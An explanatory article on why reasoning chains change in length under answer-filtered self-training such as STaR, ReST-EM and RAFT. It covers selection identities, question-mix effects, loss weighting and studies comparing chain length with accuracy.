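# Length growth in reasoning models trained on their own correct answers

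## What is answer-filtered self-training, and what counts as length growth?

Answer-filtered self-training improves a language model's reasoning by training it on text it wrote itself. The model attempts a set of questions with known answers and writes out its working each time. A program compares each final answer with the known one and discards the attempts that got it wrong. The model is trained on the rest and can then attempt the questions again. Most of the work concerns mathematics, programming problems and multiple-choice tests, where a program can check the answers. The method dates from the early 2020s and is still in use. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, point to stages of this kind in the training of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, where the stages served partly to clean up overlong reasoning.

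Answer-filtered self-training is attractive because it doesn't require people to write out solutions by hand. However, nobody checks the working, and its length can drift. Longer working takes more computation and time, and whether it improves the answers is disputed.

### Tokens, chains and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To write each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it yields a single output per question. Sampling at a higher "temperature" picks less probable tokens more often, so a hundred attempts at one question can produce many different outputs. An output ends when the model produces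 an end token or reaches a preset limit. Its length is the number of tokens it contains.

A chain of thought, or chain for short, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. When adding numbers, for example, the model might write down each carried digit so that it can use it in the next step.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make those examples more probable. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write the quantity to maximize as the sum over t of log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), where x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the example. The end marker is normally one of those tokens, so fine-tuning also teaches a model when to stop.

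### One round of STaR

The best-known version is the Self-Taught Reasoner. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The prompts begin with a few worked examples that show the model what a chain of reasoning should look like. One of the tasks is addition, such as 624 + 259.

The model works through the sum from the right. It adds 4 and 9, writes 3 and carries 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, adds 6 and 2 to get 8, and answers 883. The answer filter, which checks only the final answer, compares 883 with the stored answer and keeps the chain because the two match.

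Now suppose the model forgets the carry and answers 873. The filter rejects the chain, and STaR then tries a step called rationalization, in which the prompt includes the right answer, 883, as a hint and the model writes new working. If this attempt ends in 883, STaR deletes the hint and adds the working to the training data, as though the model had solved the sum unaided. Without this step, a question the model always fails provides no training signal, and progress stops once the model runs out of new questions it can solve.

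Each round ends with fine-tuning on all the kept chains. The new model then writes the chains for the next round, and the loop repeats until accuracy levels off. With hints, one round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%.

How reliably the filter selects sound reasoning depends on the task. When the task is adding numbers, faulty working nearly always produces a wrong answer, so a right answer is decent evidence of sound working. Zelikman and colleagues also used CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, where a blind guess passes the filter one time in five regardless of the reasoning. Rationalization, which gives the model hints, makes this worse. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that it produced many more chains with right answers and wrong reasoning, and Koh and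 colleagues switched it off for mathematics because it lowered accuracy.

### More samples, more rounds

STaR makes one greedy attempt per question, plus the retry with the hint. Most of its successors drop the hint and sample more chains per question. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which draws up to 100 chains per question and runs for one round. Its filter removes chains with arithmetic errors as well as those with wrong answers.

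ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, samples many solutions per problem and repeats the training over several rounds. For each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, they sampled 32 solutions and kept at most ten correct ones. Three ordinary rounds reached 41.9% on the test problems, while one round with three times the data reached 40.3%, so repeating the rounds helped beyond supplying more data.

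Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) introduced RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning, in *RAFT* to make a chatbot's replies more helpful and less harmful. For each prompt, their model wrote several replies, a second model trained on human preferences scored them, and the best one went into the training data. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, replaced the scoring model with an answer checker and sampled four reasoning chains per question. With the checker, a question with no correct attempts adds nothing to the training data, whereas the original RAFT takes one reply from every prompt.

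All these loops are forms of expert iteration, which Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced in 2017. In their method, a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower, stronger "expert", then helps build a better expert. In answer-filtered self-training, the expert is the model's own output with the failures removed.

STaR and ReST-EM fine-tune the original model afresh on the latest chains in each round, while RAFT continues from the latest model. Koh and colleagues call these strategies resetting and accumulating. Zelikman and colleagues chose resetting to avoid overfitting (learning the training questions too closely). Singh and colleagues compared the two on programming problems and found similar accuracy on the task itself, but the reset models did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data. With resetting, a tendency towards longer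 chains can pass to the next round only through the chains that the previous model wrote, whereas with accumulating it also carries over in the weights.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same kind of automatic check, but it lowers the probability of outputs that fail as well as raising the probability of outputs that pass. Xiong and colleagues treat this use of wrong answers as a key difference between RAFT and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each output against others for the same question.

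### Four averages that can disagree

A claim that "length grew" may refer to the average length of everything the model wrote in training, of its correct outputs only, of the kept set (the chains that become training data), or of its outputs on a fixed set of test questions. One of these averages can rise while another falls.

Suppose a model attempts two training questions 100 times each. On the easy question, its 90 correct attempts use 200 tokens each and its 10 wrong attempts use 400. On the hard question, its 10 correct attempts use 600 tokens each and its 90 wrong attempts use 1,000. The developers keep at most ten correct chains per question, and their test set contains only questions like the hard one. The table shows the four averages at the start, after the model improves on hard questions, and under a limit on output length.

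| Average length in tokens | At the start | Pass rate on hard questions rises from 10% to 50% | At the start, with a 500-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 590 | 510 | 360 |
| Correct outputs | 240 | 343 | 200 |
| Kept set | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Outputs on the test set | 960 | 800 | 500 |

The model's way of writing does not change between the first two columns. A right answer to the hard question takes 600 tokens in both. The only difference is that the model is right more often, which lowers one training average, raises another and leaves the third unchanged.

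Wrong attempts are longer than right ones in the invented example, as they usually are in practice. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports this pattern for nearly all the models it covers. So a model that gets more questions right will tend to have a shorter average length overall, even if it solves each question exactly as before.

The same problem occurs in actual training runs. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, rewarded a 4-billion-weight model, Qwen3-4B, for short outputs during reinforcement learning. Average length fell and then rose again, even though the correct outputs kept getting shorter, because the wrong ones stayed long and pulled the average up. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), training that favoured short responses reduced the overall average, but mainly by shortening the wrong ones. In both cases,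 the overall average reflected the model's wrong outputs more than its correct ones.

The kept set is seldom identical to the full set of correct outputs. Yuan and colleagues kept one chain for each distinct list of equations, which reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's yield from 53.3 correct chains per question to 5.25. If a short chain and a long one contained the same equations, only one was kept. They then added the original human solutions, so some of the training data did not come from the model. Easy questions are also overrepresented. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) attributes this to drawing the same number of samples for every question, since easy questions then yield more accepted chains. Over ten rounds on a science test, Koh and colleagues found that the model trained on the hardest questions once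 or twice and on the easiest 10 to 13 times. A limit such as ReST-EM's ten chains per problem reduces the imbalance but does not help with questions that have no correct attempts.

A fixed test set gives the cleanest comparison of the four from one round to the next, because the questions stay the same. The outputs still include both right and wrong answers, so it is safest to report the lengths of right and wrong outputs separately.

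### Longer is not the same as wordier

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) defines a response as verbose if and only if a shorter one could carry the same meaning, so verbosity can't be determined from a token count alone. In STaR's addition task, for example, the working has a line for each pair of digits, and a five-digit sum needs more lines than a two-digit one. Without hints, the model generally mastered sums of one length before it did well on the next. Its correct chains would therefore get longer on average as it learned, even with no unnecessary lines.

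Difficulty also confuses comparisons between attempts at the same question. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, note that a model's longer chains come disproportionately from attempts that were going badly. For one version of Qwen3-4B, the relation between length and accuracy nearly disappeared when they compared only chains that followed the same plan. The raw correlation was −0.252, which on its own would suggest that extra text does harm.

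Added text is padding if it could be removed without lowering the chance of a right answer, and deliberation if it raises that chance by computing, checking or trying an alternative. Length is better evidence of padding when it doesn't vary with the problem's difficulty. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) treats chains that stay long on both easy and hard problems as a sign of degenerate looping, and finds more repeated phrases in models that write longer chains. Counts of repeated phrases need careful interpretation, because some repetition is unavoidable in any long text.

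### What a token cap does

Developers set a maximum output length, called the token cap. A chain that reaches the cap is truncated, usually before the final answer, so it usually counts as wrong. The cap affects each of the four averages.

The average over all outputs counts a truncated chain at the length of the cap, so it understates how long the outputs would have been without the cap. Raising the cap can therefore produce apparent growth without any training. Truncated chains mostly disappear from the correct outputs and the kept set, so a cap makes the filter favor short chains even though the filter has no rule about length. In the last column of the table, every attempt at the hard question is cut off, so that question supplies no training data and the kept set shrinks to short chains on the easy question.

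The token cap used in testing may differ from the one used in training. He and colleagues trained with a cap of 6,144 tokens and tested with 16,384. Xiong and colleagues used 4,096 for both, and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, trained with 3,072. These differences alone mean that average lengths from different papers are seldom comparable.

Truncation can account for nearly all of a change in average output length. *GlyphBench* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, compares a model before and after training on the same reasoning problems, with a cap of about 32,000 tokens. The share of truncated outputs fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, and average length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Excluding the truncated outputs, each counted at the full length of the cap, leaves an average of roughly 6,000 tokens both before and after training, so the finished answers hardly changed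 in length.

### The puzzle

Caps aside, the procedure contains nothing about length. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to maximizing the expected number of right answers. The gradient of that objective, which gives the direction in which training moves the weights, is

Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, rᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is a question, rᵢ the model's chain, ŷᵢ the model's answer and yᵢ the known answer. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is the filter: it equals one if the two answers match and zero if they do not. It is one for a right answer after 50 tokens and one for a right answer after 5,000. If the filter never scores length, why should length change at all?

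## How can a filter that reads only the answer change the length of the reasoning?

A filter that reads only the answer can still change the average length of the reasoning chains if short and long chains pass at different rates. When long chains pass more often, they make up a larger share of the kept set than of the original samples, so the average rises. When they pass less often, the average falls.

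### The shift in one round

Let L be the length of a sampled chain, and let A equal one if the chain passes the answer filter and zero if it fails. The pass rate p is the average of A. The average length of the kept chains is E[LA] / p, because multiplying by A removes the failures from the total and dividing by p averages over the chains that remain. Subtracting the average length of all the chains, E[L], gives

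E[L | A = 1] − E[L] = (E[LA] − p · E[L]) / p = Cov(L, A) / p

The covariance, Cov(L, A), is positive when longer chains tend to pass and negative when they tend to fail.

Suppose that 20% of a model's chains have 600 tokens and pass 60% of the time, while the other 80% have 200 tokens and pass 50% of the time. The average chain has 280 tokens. Out of every 100 chains, 12 long ones and 40 short ones pass, so the pass rate is 0.52 and the kept chains average about 292 tokens. The identity gives the same increase of about 12 tokens, since the covariance is 152 − 0.52 × 280 = 6.4 and 6.4 / 0.52 ≈ 12.

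Twelve tokens is a small change, given that the long chains are three times the length of the short ones and have a pass rate ten points higher. One reason is that the filter removes only about half of the chains. Because A is either one or zero, the shift equals (1 − p) times the gap in average length between passing and failing chains. Here the gap is about 26 tokens, and the filter moves the average by 48% of that gap. For a model that passes 95% of the time, the filter would move the average by only 5% of the gap.

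The derivation also holds if L measures something other than length, such as the number of equations in a chain or whether the model restates the question before it starts. Any trait that correlates positively with passing becomes more common in the kept set, even though the filter doesn't score it.

Biologists know this result as part of the Price equation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the change in a population's average trait as Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz). Here z is the trait, w is a parent's contribution to the next generation relative to the average, and Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. If the parents are sampled chains and the trait is length, a failed chain has w = 0 and a passing chain has w = 1/p, so the first term is the identity above. The second term would cover any difference between the kept chains and the chains that the model writes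 after training on them. Gardner stresses that the equation defines selection but doesn't predict its course. Likewise, the identity doesn't predict whether long chains will pass more often, perhaps because they contain checks, or less often, perhaps because the model couldn't find a solution.

A positive covariance between length and correctness also does not mean that length helps. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) applied the first term of the Price equation to young superb fairy-wrens, 40% of which died in the four weeks after leaving the nest. Survival here is close to a pass-or-fail filter. Heavier nestlings survived more often, so the survivors were heavier on average than the whole brood. But the study found no sign that genes for higher mass improved survival. Mass and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that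 good conditions produced both heavier nestlings and more survivors. Question difficulty can play a similar role for chains of thought, since it affects both how much the model writes and how often it is right.

### Which questions supply the kept chains

Suppose the training set has one easy question, with 150-token chains that pass 90% of the time, and one hard question, with 600-token chains that pass 10% of the time. The model attempts each equally often. Its chains average 375 tokens, but nine out of ten correct chains answer the easy question, so the chains the filter keeps average 195 tokens.

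The average length can fall this way even if longer chains do better on both questions. Suppose half of the easy question's chains have 100 tokens and an 88% pass rate, and the other half have 200 tokens and a 92% pass rate. For the hard question, half have 500 tokens and an 8% pass rate, and the other half have 700 tokens and a 12% pass rate. Filtering raises the average from 150 to 151 tokens on the easy question and from 600 to 620 on the hard one, but the average over both falls from 375 to 198. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

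The covariance splits into two parts that show where the reversal comes from:

Cov(L, A) = E[Cov(L, A | question)] + Cov(average length for the question, pass rate for the question)

In the example, the within-question part is +1.5 and the between-question part is −90. Gardner describes how biologists use the same split to separate selection within social groups from selection between them.

Developers decide how many correct chains to collect for each question, so they can change the between-question part without changing the model. The table shows three rules for choosing that number, applied to the two questions.

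| Rule for building the kept set | Share of chains from the hard question | Average tokens if length and passing are unrelated within each question | Average tokens if longer chains pass more often, as above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal samples per question, keep every correct chain | 10% | 195 | 198 |
| Equal number of correct chains per question | 50% | 375 | 386 |
| Correct chains in proportion to the question's failure rate | 90% | 555 | 573 |

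The choice of rule changes the average length by about 360 tokens, while the advantage of longer chains within each question adds at most 18. A change in the average length of the kept chains is therefore poor evidence of whether the filter favours long or short chains on any given question.

Keeping one randomly chosen correct chain per question follows the middle rule and removes the between-question effect, as long as every question yields a correct chain. With only four samples per question, the hard question would yield none about 66% of the time. Over many such pairs of questions, the kept chains would then average about 265 tokens instead of 375. With 100 samples per question, this shortfall almost disappears.

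### How strong is the tilt towards easy questions?

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the tilt toward easy problems in part of MetaMathQA, a public dataset of filtered solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote to the MATH training problems. GPT-3.5 was not the model being trained, but the filter works the same way. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels has the most problems but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions. More than half of the hardest problems had no correct solution, compared with about 2% of the easiest.

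Tong and colleagues' remedy is to sample hard questions more. Uniform, the second rule in the table, keeps sampling until each question has 40 correct chains. Prop2Diff, the third, aims for a number of correct chains proportional to the question's failure rate, with 192 for the hardest. The Prop2Diff dataset averages 107 chains per problem at the hardest level and 14 at the easiest. Both versions found at least one correct chain for 99.1% of the hardest problems, but building datasets of about 590,000 chains took about 150 million samples.

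The new mix improved accuracy for some models. Llama3-8B reached 46.6% on MATH after training on the Prop2Diff data, compared with 39.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary filtered data. DeepSeekMath-7B, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, gained only 0.6 points. Tong and colleagues report how many chains each question received, but the only information they give about chain length is a cap of 2,048 tokens. If harder problems need longer chains, their remedy should increase the average length of the kept chains, and Prop2Diff should increase it more than Uniform.

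Two other groups did compare lengths. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) found that models' correct chains for MATH were easier and shorter than the solutions in the original dataset, with lengths peaking at around 200 tokens. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematical questions with images. The kept chains averaged 277 tokens, against 395 in the original data. The easiest of five difficulty levels supplied 51.1% of the kept chains and the hardest almost none. In the first round, the harder levels had longer chains.

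These results fit the between-question effect but don't isolate it. Both groups compared the kept chains with the dataset's solutions, rather than with everything the model wrote before filtering, so part of the gap could reflect a difference in writing habits. For example, some of Guo and colleagues' kept chains had fewer than ten tokens and gave an answer with no reasoning, which has little to do with the mix of questions.

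Guo and colleagues also tried repeating correct chains until every solved question appeared equally often. With 16 samples per question, this cut the easiest level's share from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's share from 1.5% to 6.6%. The hardest level's share stayed small because repetition can't supply a chain for a question the model never solved.

Sampling a hard problem more times can produce a correct answer where the first attempts failed. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave each problem two attempts, then ten more if both failed, then another 100 if those failed too. They added the resulting chains to a training set of long, self-checking solutions, and the trained model's average output on a set of 500 MATH problems fell from 2,017 tokens to 1,230. Extra sampling on hard problems should lengthen output, and this fall is only weak evidence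 against that, because the filter also selected for medium length and the added chains differed in style from the existing ones.

### Is the tilt a mistake?

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* treats the tilt as an estimation error. The target is a training set in which every question counts equally and is represented by the model's own correct chains. Sampling every question the same number of times misses this target, but dividing each question's total contribution by np, the expected number of correct chains from n attempts at pass rate p, corrects the error.

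The correction gives a question with only one or two correct chains a large influence based on very little data. The method therefore also shifts samples towards hard questions, with a penalty that limits how many go to questions the model almost never solves. Apart from that penalty, the number of samples for each question is proportional to G / √p, where p is its pass rate and G measures how strongly its correct chains would change the weights. If two questions have equal G and pass rates of 90% and 10%, the hard one gets three times as many samples. The easy question then supplies three correct chains for each one from the hard question, instead of the nine it would supply with equal sampling.

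Whether the tilt toward easy questions is an error depends on what the training is meant to maximize. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyse training that takes one step on each fresh batch of samples. If every correct chain has the same weight, this training raises the average pass rate, a goal that requires easy questions to contribute more. If the correct chains are instead averaged within each question, it raises, approximately, the average logarithm of the pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%, so hard questions matter far more than they do in the plain average.

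Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. They note that the two goals are equivalent when there is only one question, since raising the pass rate also raises its logarithm. The choice of goal can therefore reverse the effect on length that comes from differences between questions, but it doesn't favor longer or shorter chains for the same question.

### How the training loss weights long chains

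Once the kept set is fixed, fine-tuning can introduce a preference about length of its own. The loss on a chain is the sum of −log p over its tokens, and developers have to combine the losses of all the chains in a batch. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on chain i, Tᵢ its length and B the number of chains. *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (2025), which concerns fine-tuning on long texts, gives the two common averages:

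Token average = Σ ℓᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

Chain average = (1/B) · Σ (ℓᵢ / Tᵢ)

If a batch has one chain of 600 tokens and one of 200, the token average gives the long chain 75% of the weight, because every token counts equally. The chain average gives each chain 50%, so a token in the long chain counts a third as much as a token in the short one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls this a hidden length bias and warns that token averaging can teach a model to ramble.

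For fine-tuning on a fixed kept set, however, chain averaging distorts length because it divides each chain's loss by the chain's length, Tᵢ. A model that fitted this loss perfectly would produce each chain with a probability proportional to 1/Tᵢ, which favours short chains. Adding up the losses without dividing counts each chain once, so a perfect fit would reproduce the kept set's distribution of lengths. Token averaging has nearly the same target when every batch contains about the same number of tokens, because it then divides the sum by a nearly constant number.

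In the first example, the filter raised the average from 280 tokens to 292. Training with token averaging would move the model's average toward 292. Chain averaging would move it toward about 236, the harmonic mean of the kept lengths, and would cut the share of 600-token chains from 23% to 9%. Chain averaging would therefore more than cancel the filter's effect. The covariance identity still holds for chain averaging if A/L, the weight a chain receives in training, replaces A. A short fine-tuning run would not reach either target. With only one chain per batch, the two averages are identical.

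Developers have chosen between the averages with long outputs in mind. *LongWriter* (2024), which trained models to write texts of more than 10,000 words, used token averaging after finding that chain averaging gave worse results on long outputs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) began fine-tuning with a token average, then switched to an average over conversations so that long outputs would dominate less. Summing the losses without dividing avoids the preference for short chains, but *Hierarchical Balance Packing* found that the gradients became enormous as the texts grew longer. It therefore divided the sum by the average number of tokens per example across the whole batch, which leaves the relative weights of the chains in that batch unchanged.

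Published formulas for answer-filtered self-training differ in whether they divide a chain's loss by its length. Ding et al. and Guo et al. sum the loss over each chain's tokens without dividing by its length. The gradient-variance work uses RAFT++, a version of RAFT that limits how far each update can move the model. Its formula divides by chain length, as GRPO's does for both right and wrong answers. Two runs that start from the same model and train on the same kept chains could therefore push length in opposite directions.

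## Do longer chains pass the answer check more often?

When a reasoning model already writes long chains, its longer chains tend to be correct less often than its shorter ones across repeated attempts at the same question. Among models that write short chains, the relation is weak or inconsistent, and some older studies found that longer reasoning helped. These comparisons show whether filtering for correct answers favors shorter or longer chains, but not whether length itself helps or hurts.

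### Why extra text could help

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers, which limits how many sequential steps a calculation can have within one pass. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can continue a calculation from an intermediate result. A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens can put a calculation through 3,200 layers in sequence.

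Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a model with a fixed number of layers that writes a chain of T steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. They proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a trained model makes good use of its extra tokens.

Small steps are also easier to get right than large ones. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 as an example. A model can do one addition per step and finish in six steps, or three per step and finish in two. The second chain is shorter, but the model has to do more in each step without writing out the intermediate sums.

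Rechecking an answer can fix mistakes or introduce them. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p, and a recheck repairs a fraction r of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by (1 − p)r − ps. If r is 20% and s is 5%, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 5 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. Rechecking could therefore raise the pass rate on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

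Early evidence suggested that longer chains were more often correct. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) found that prompts whose worked examples had more reasoning steps led to higher accuracy. They also sampled several chains per question and found that a vote among the chains with the most steps worked better than a vote among all of them.

In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) lengthened the reasoning in the examples. According to *When using Chain of Thought, what is the optimal number of steps*, an article from the software company Kore.ai, this improved accuracy even when the extra steps added no information. Sufficient length mattered more than whether the example reasoning was correct. Accuracy improved most on complex tasks.

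Neither study used models trained specifically for long reasoning. Most of their evidence also comes from changing the prompt, which can alter how a model approaches a problem as well as how much it writes. Only the voting experiment by Fu and colleagues compared a model's longer and shorter chains for the same question.

### Why long chains could fail more often

If every step has a 1% chance of a mistake that makes the final answer wrong, a 20-step chain gets the right answer 82% of the time and a 100-step chain 37% of the time. This is the simplest argument that longer chains pass the check less often, and it is strongest for models that never correct their mistakes.

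A chain can also be long because the model can't find the answer. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, give an example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In a word problem about two dog walkers, the model has to find a nonzero number x. Its equations keep giving x = 0, so it tries one reading of the question after another, starting most new attempts with "Wait". The answer is 5, which takes only a few lines of algebra with the right equation. In another example, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the text ends up as strings of "Wait" and stray punctuation.

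Counts of such words fit this account. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, compared right and wrong chains for the same question, adjusting for length, and found that the wrong ones had a higher density of words such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively", and of hedges such as "perhaps". Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, found that one model's wrong chains on competition mathematics contained an average of 352 of these turning-back words, against 95 in its right ones. Their count pools easy and hard questions, but the difference remained in almost every comparison of chains of similar length.

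Truncated chains usually fail the check too, even when their reasoning is sound. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* tested three small reasoning models under different length caps and found that lower caps reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long answers.

### An optimum between too short and too long

If very short chains force a model into steps that are too hard, and very long ones give it too many chances to slip, accuracy should rise with length and then fall. Wu and colleagues turn this into a formula. A task has T operations, such as additions, and the model divides them equally among N steps. Two things can go wrong at each step. The model may pick the wrong sub-problem, with probability T/C, where C is a constant that is larger for models trained on harder tasks. It may also pick the right sub-problem and get the wrong answer, with probability T/(NM),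 where M measures the model's ability. The chance of a right final answer is

A(N) = α · [(1 − T/C) · (1 − T/(NM))]^N

where α is a constant that doesn't depend on N. Take a task with 20 operations, and let M = 40, C = 2,000 and α = 1. Doing everything in one step then fails about half the time.

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 49.5% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 54.1% | 49.3% | 36.6% |

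The best number of steps is

N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1)), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

Here W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which gives the solution w ≤ −1 of w·eʷ = x. In the example, N* is 3.9. Doubling the task size raises it to 5.7, and doubling the model's ability lowers it to 1.9. Wu and colleagues prove for their model in general that harder tasks need longer chains and stronger models need shorter ones.

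The rise in the table is shallow because the formula makes a step's error rate proportional to its size, so halving the size of the steps halves the error rate of each but doubles their number. If large steps are disproportionately hard, the rise is steeper, and Wu and colleagues extend their result to such error rates. A more serious limitation is the formula's assumption that one mistake always ruins the answer. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as more ways to divide a task, so the formula doesn't account for a late check that repairs an early mistake.

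To test the theory, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on addition problems and used a control token to set the number of additions per step. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 95% with 6, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Because the researchers set the chain length, the long chains weren't a result of the model getting lost, and the extra steps did cause failures in this setting. Across the experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as chains got longer. The peak came at longer chains for bigger problems and at shorter chains for deeper models.

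The same pattern appears in Qwen2.5, a family of general-purpose models that write fairly short chains. Each model produced 60 solutions of deliberately varied length for each of 30 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The most accurate length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones. Luck probably accounts for part of that gap, because the best length was chosen after seeing the results, and with 60 solutions spread over many lengths, some length will do well by chance.

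### Many attempts at the same question

Both experiments set the length of the chains, so neither shows whether longer chains pass the answer check more often in a model's ordinary output. To test that, researchers sample repeatedly from one model and compare the chains for each question.

Hassid and colleagues tested four large reasoning models, drawing 20 chains per question. They discarded chains that hit the 32,768-token cap, so truncation can't explain their results. The table shows how accuracy, averaged over three 30-problem mathematics competitions, depends on which chain supplies the answer.

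| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The clearest result in the table is that the longest chain did worst for every model. The advantage of the shortest chain over a random one is less certain: it is between 2 and 5 points for three of the models and reverses in some individual competitions. On the 2025 AIME, a hard contest for American high-school students, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest chains and 72.3% with random ones. Each problem there is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little. A filter applied to these models would shorten the average chain mainly by removing the longest ones.

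For *ShorterBetter*, Yi and colleagues sampled ten chains for each of 150 mathematics problems from five sources. They kept only the problems that had both right and wrong chains, then averaged the difference in length between the two. Wrong chains were longer by 5,541 tokens in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and by 5,910 tokens in the version with 7 billion weights. Yi and colleagues don't report excluding truncated chains, so the cap on length may have contributed to the difference.

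*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* ranks ten chains per question from shortest to longest and calculates the accuracy at each rank. This can reveal a peak at intermediate lengths, which could be missed by comparing only the average lengths of right and wrong chains, or only the shortest and longest chains. Each rank contains one chain from every question, so the mix of easy and hard questions is the same at every rank. The paper tests two reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. R1-Distill was most accurate at the second-shortest chain on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. R1-Preview, which had further reinforcement learning, was most accurate at the shortest chain on MATH and the second-shortest on GSM8K.

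The pass rate rises with chain length at first, but it soon starts to fall, and most of the chains these models write are in the range where longer chains pass less often. Part of the fall may come from the cap of 8,000 tokens, since the wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens and many were probably cut off.

The full-size DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also rises with chain length and then falls, based on 50 chains for each of 30 AIME problems, although the pattern is clearer on some problems than on others. In multiplication, the pattern depends on difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 always succeeds with numbers of up to six digits and nearly always fails with numbers of more than twelve, whatever the length of the chain. Between these extremes, accuracy rises and then falls as chains get longer. Only this middle group matters for the within-question part of the filter's effect, because a filter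 that keeps every chain for a question, or none, can't favour any length.

### Models that write short chains

Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared reasoning models with general-purpose ones, using 100 chains per question from the former and 256 from the latter. They tested competition mathematics, science questions and programming, and left out questions that a model always or never got right. In the reasoning models, correct chains were shorter than incorrect ones. The general-purpose models showed little difference, except for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME problems, and the researchers conclude that length and accuracy have no stable correlation in these models.

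*Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the same general-purpose models. In 128 chains for each problem in AMC23, a set of competition problems somewhat easier than AIME, accuracy clearly fell as chain length increased, both overall and within individual problems. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern on the 2025 AIME.

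The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured the difference between right and wrong chains in tokens, which will be small if all of a model's chains are short. Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted chains into length intervals and measured accuracy in each, so a difference of 200 tokens could matter as much for a short-chain model as a difference of 5,000 for a long-chain one. The studies also used different problems. For models that write short chains, the evidence supports either no relation between length and accuracy or a modest advantage for shorter chains. Neither study reproduces the advantage for longer chains that Fu and colleagues found in older models.

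### Easy questions and hard ones

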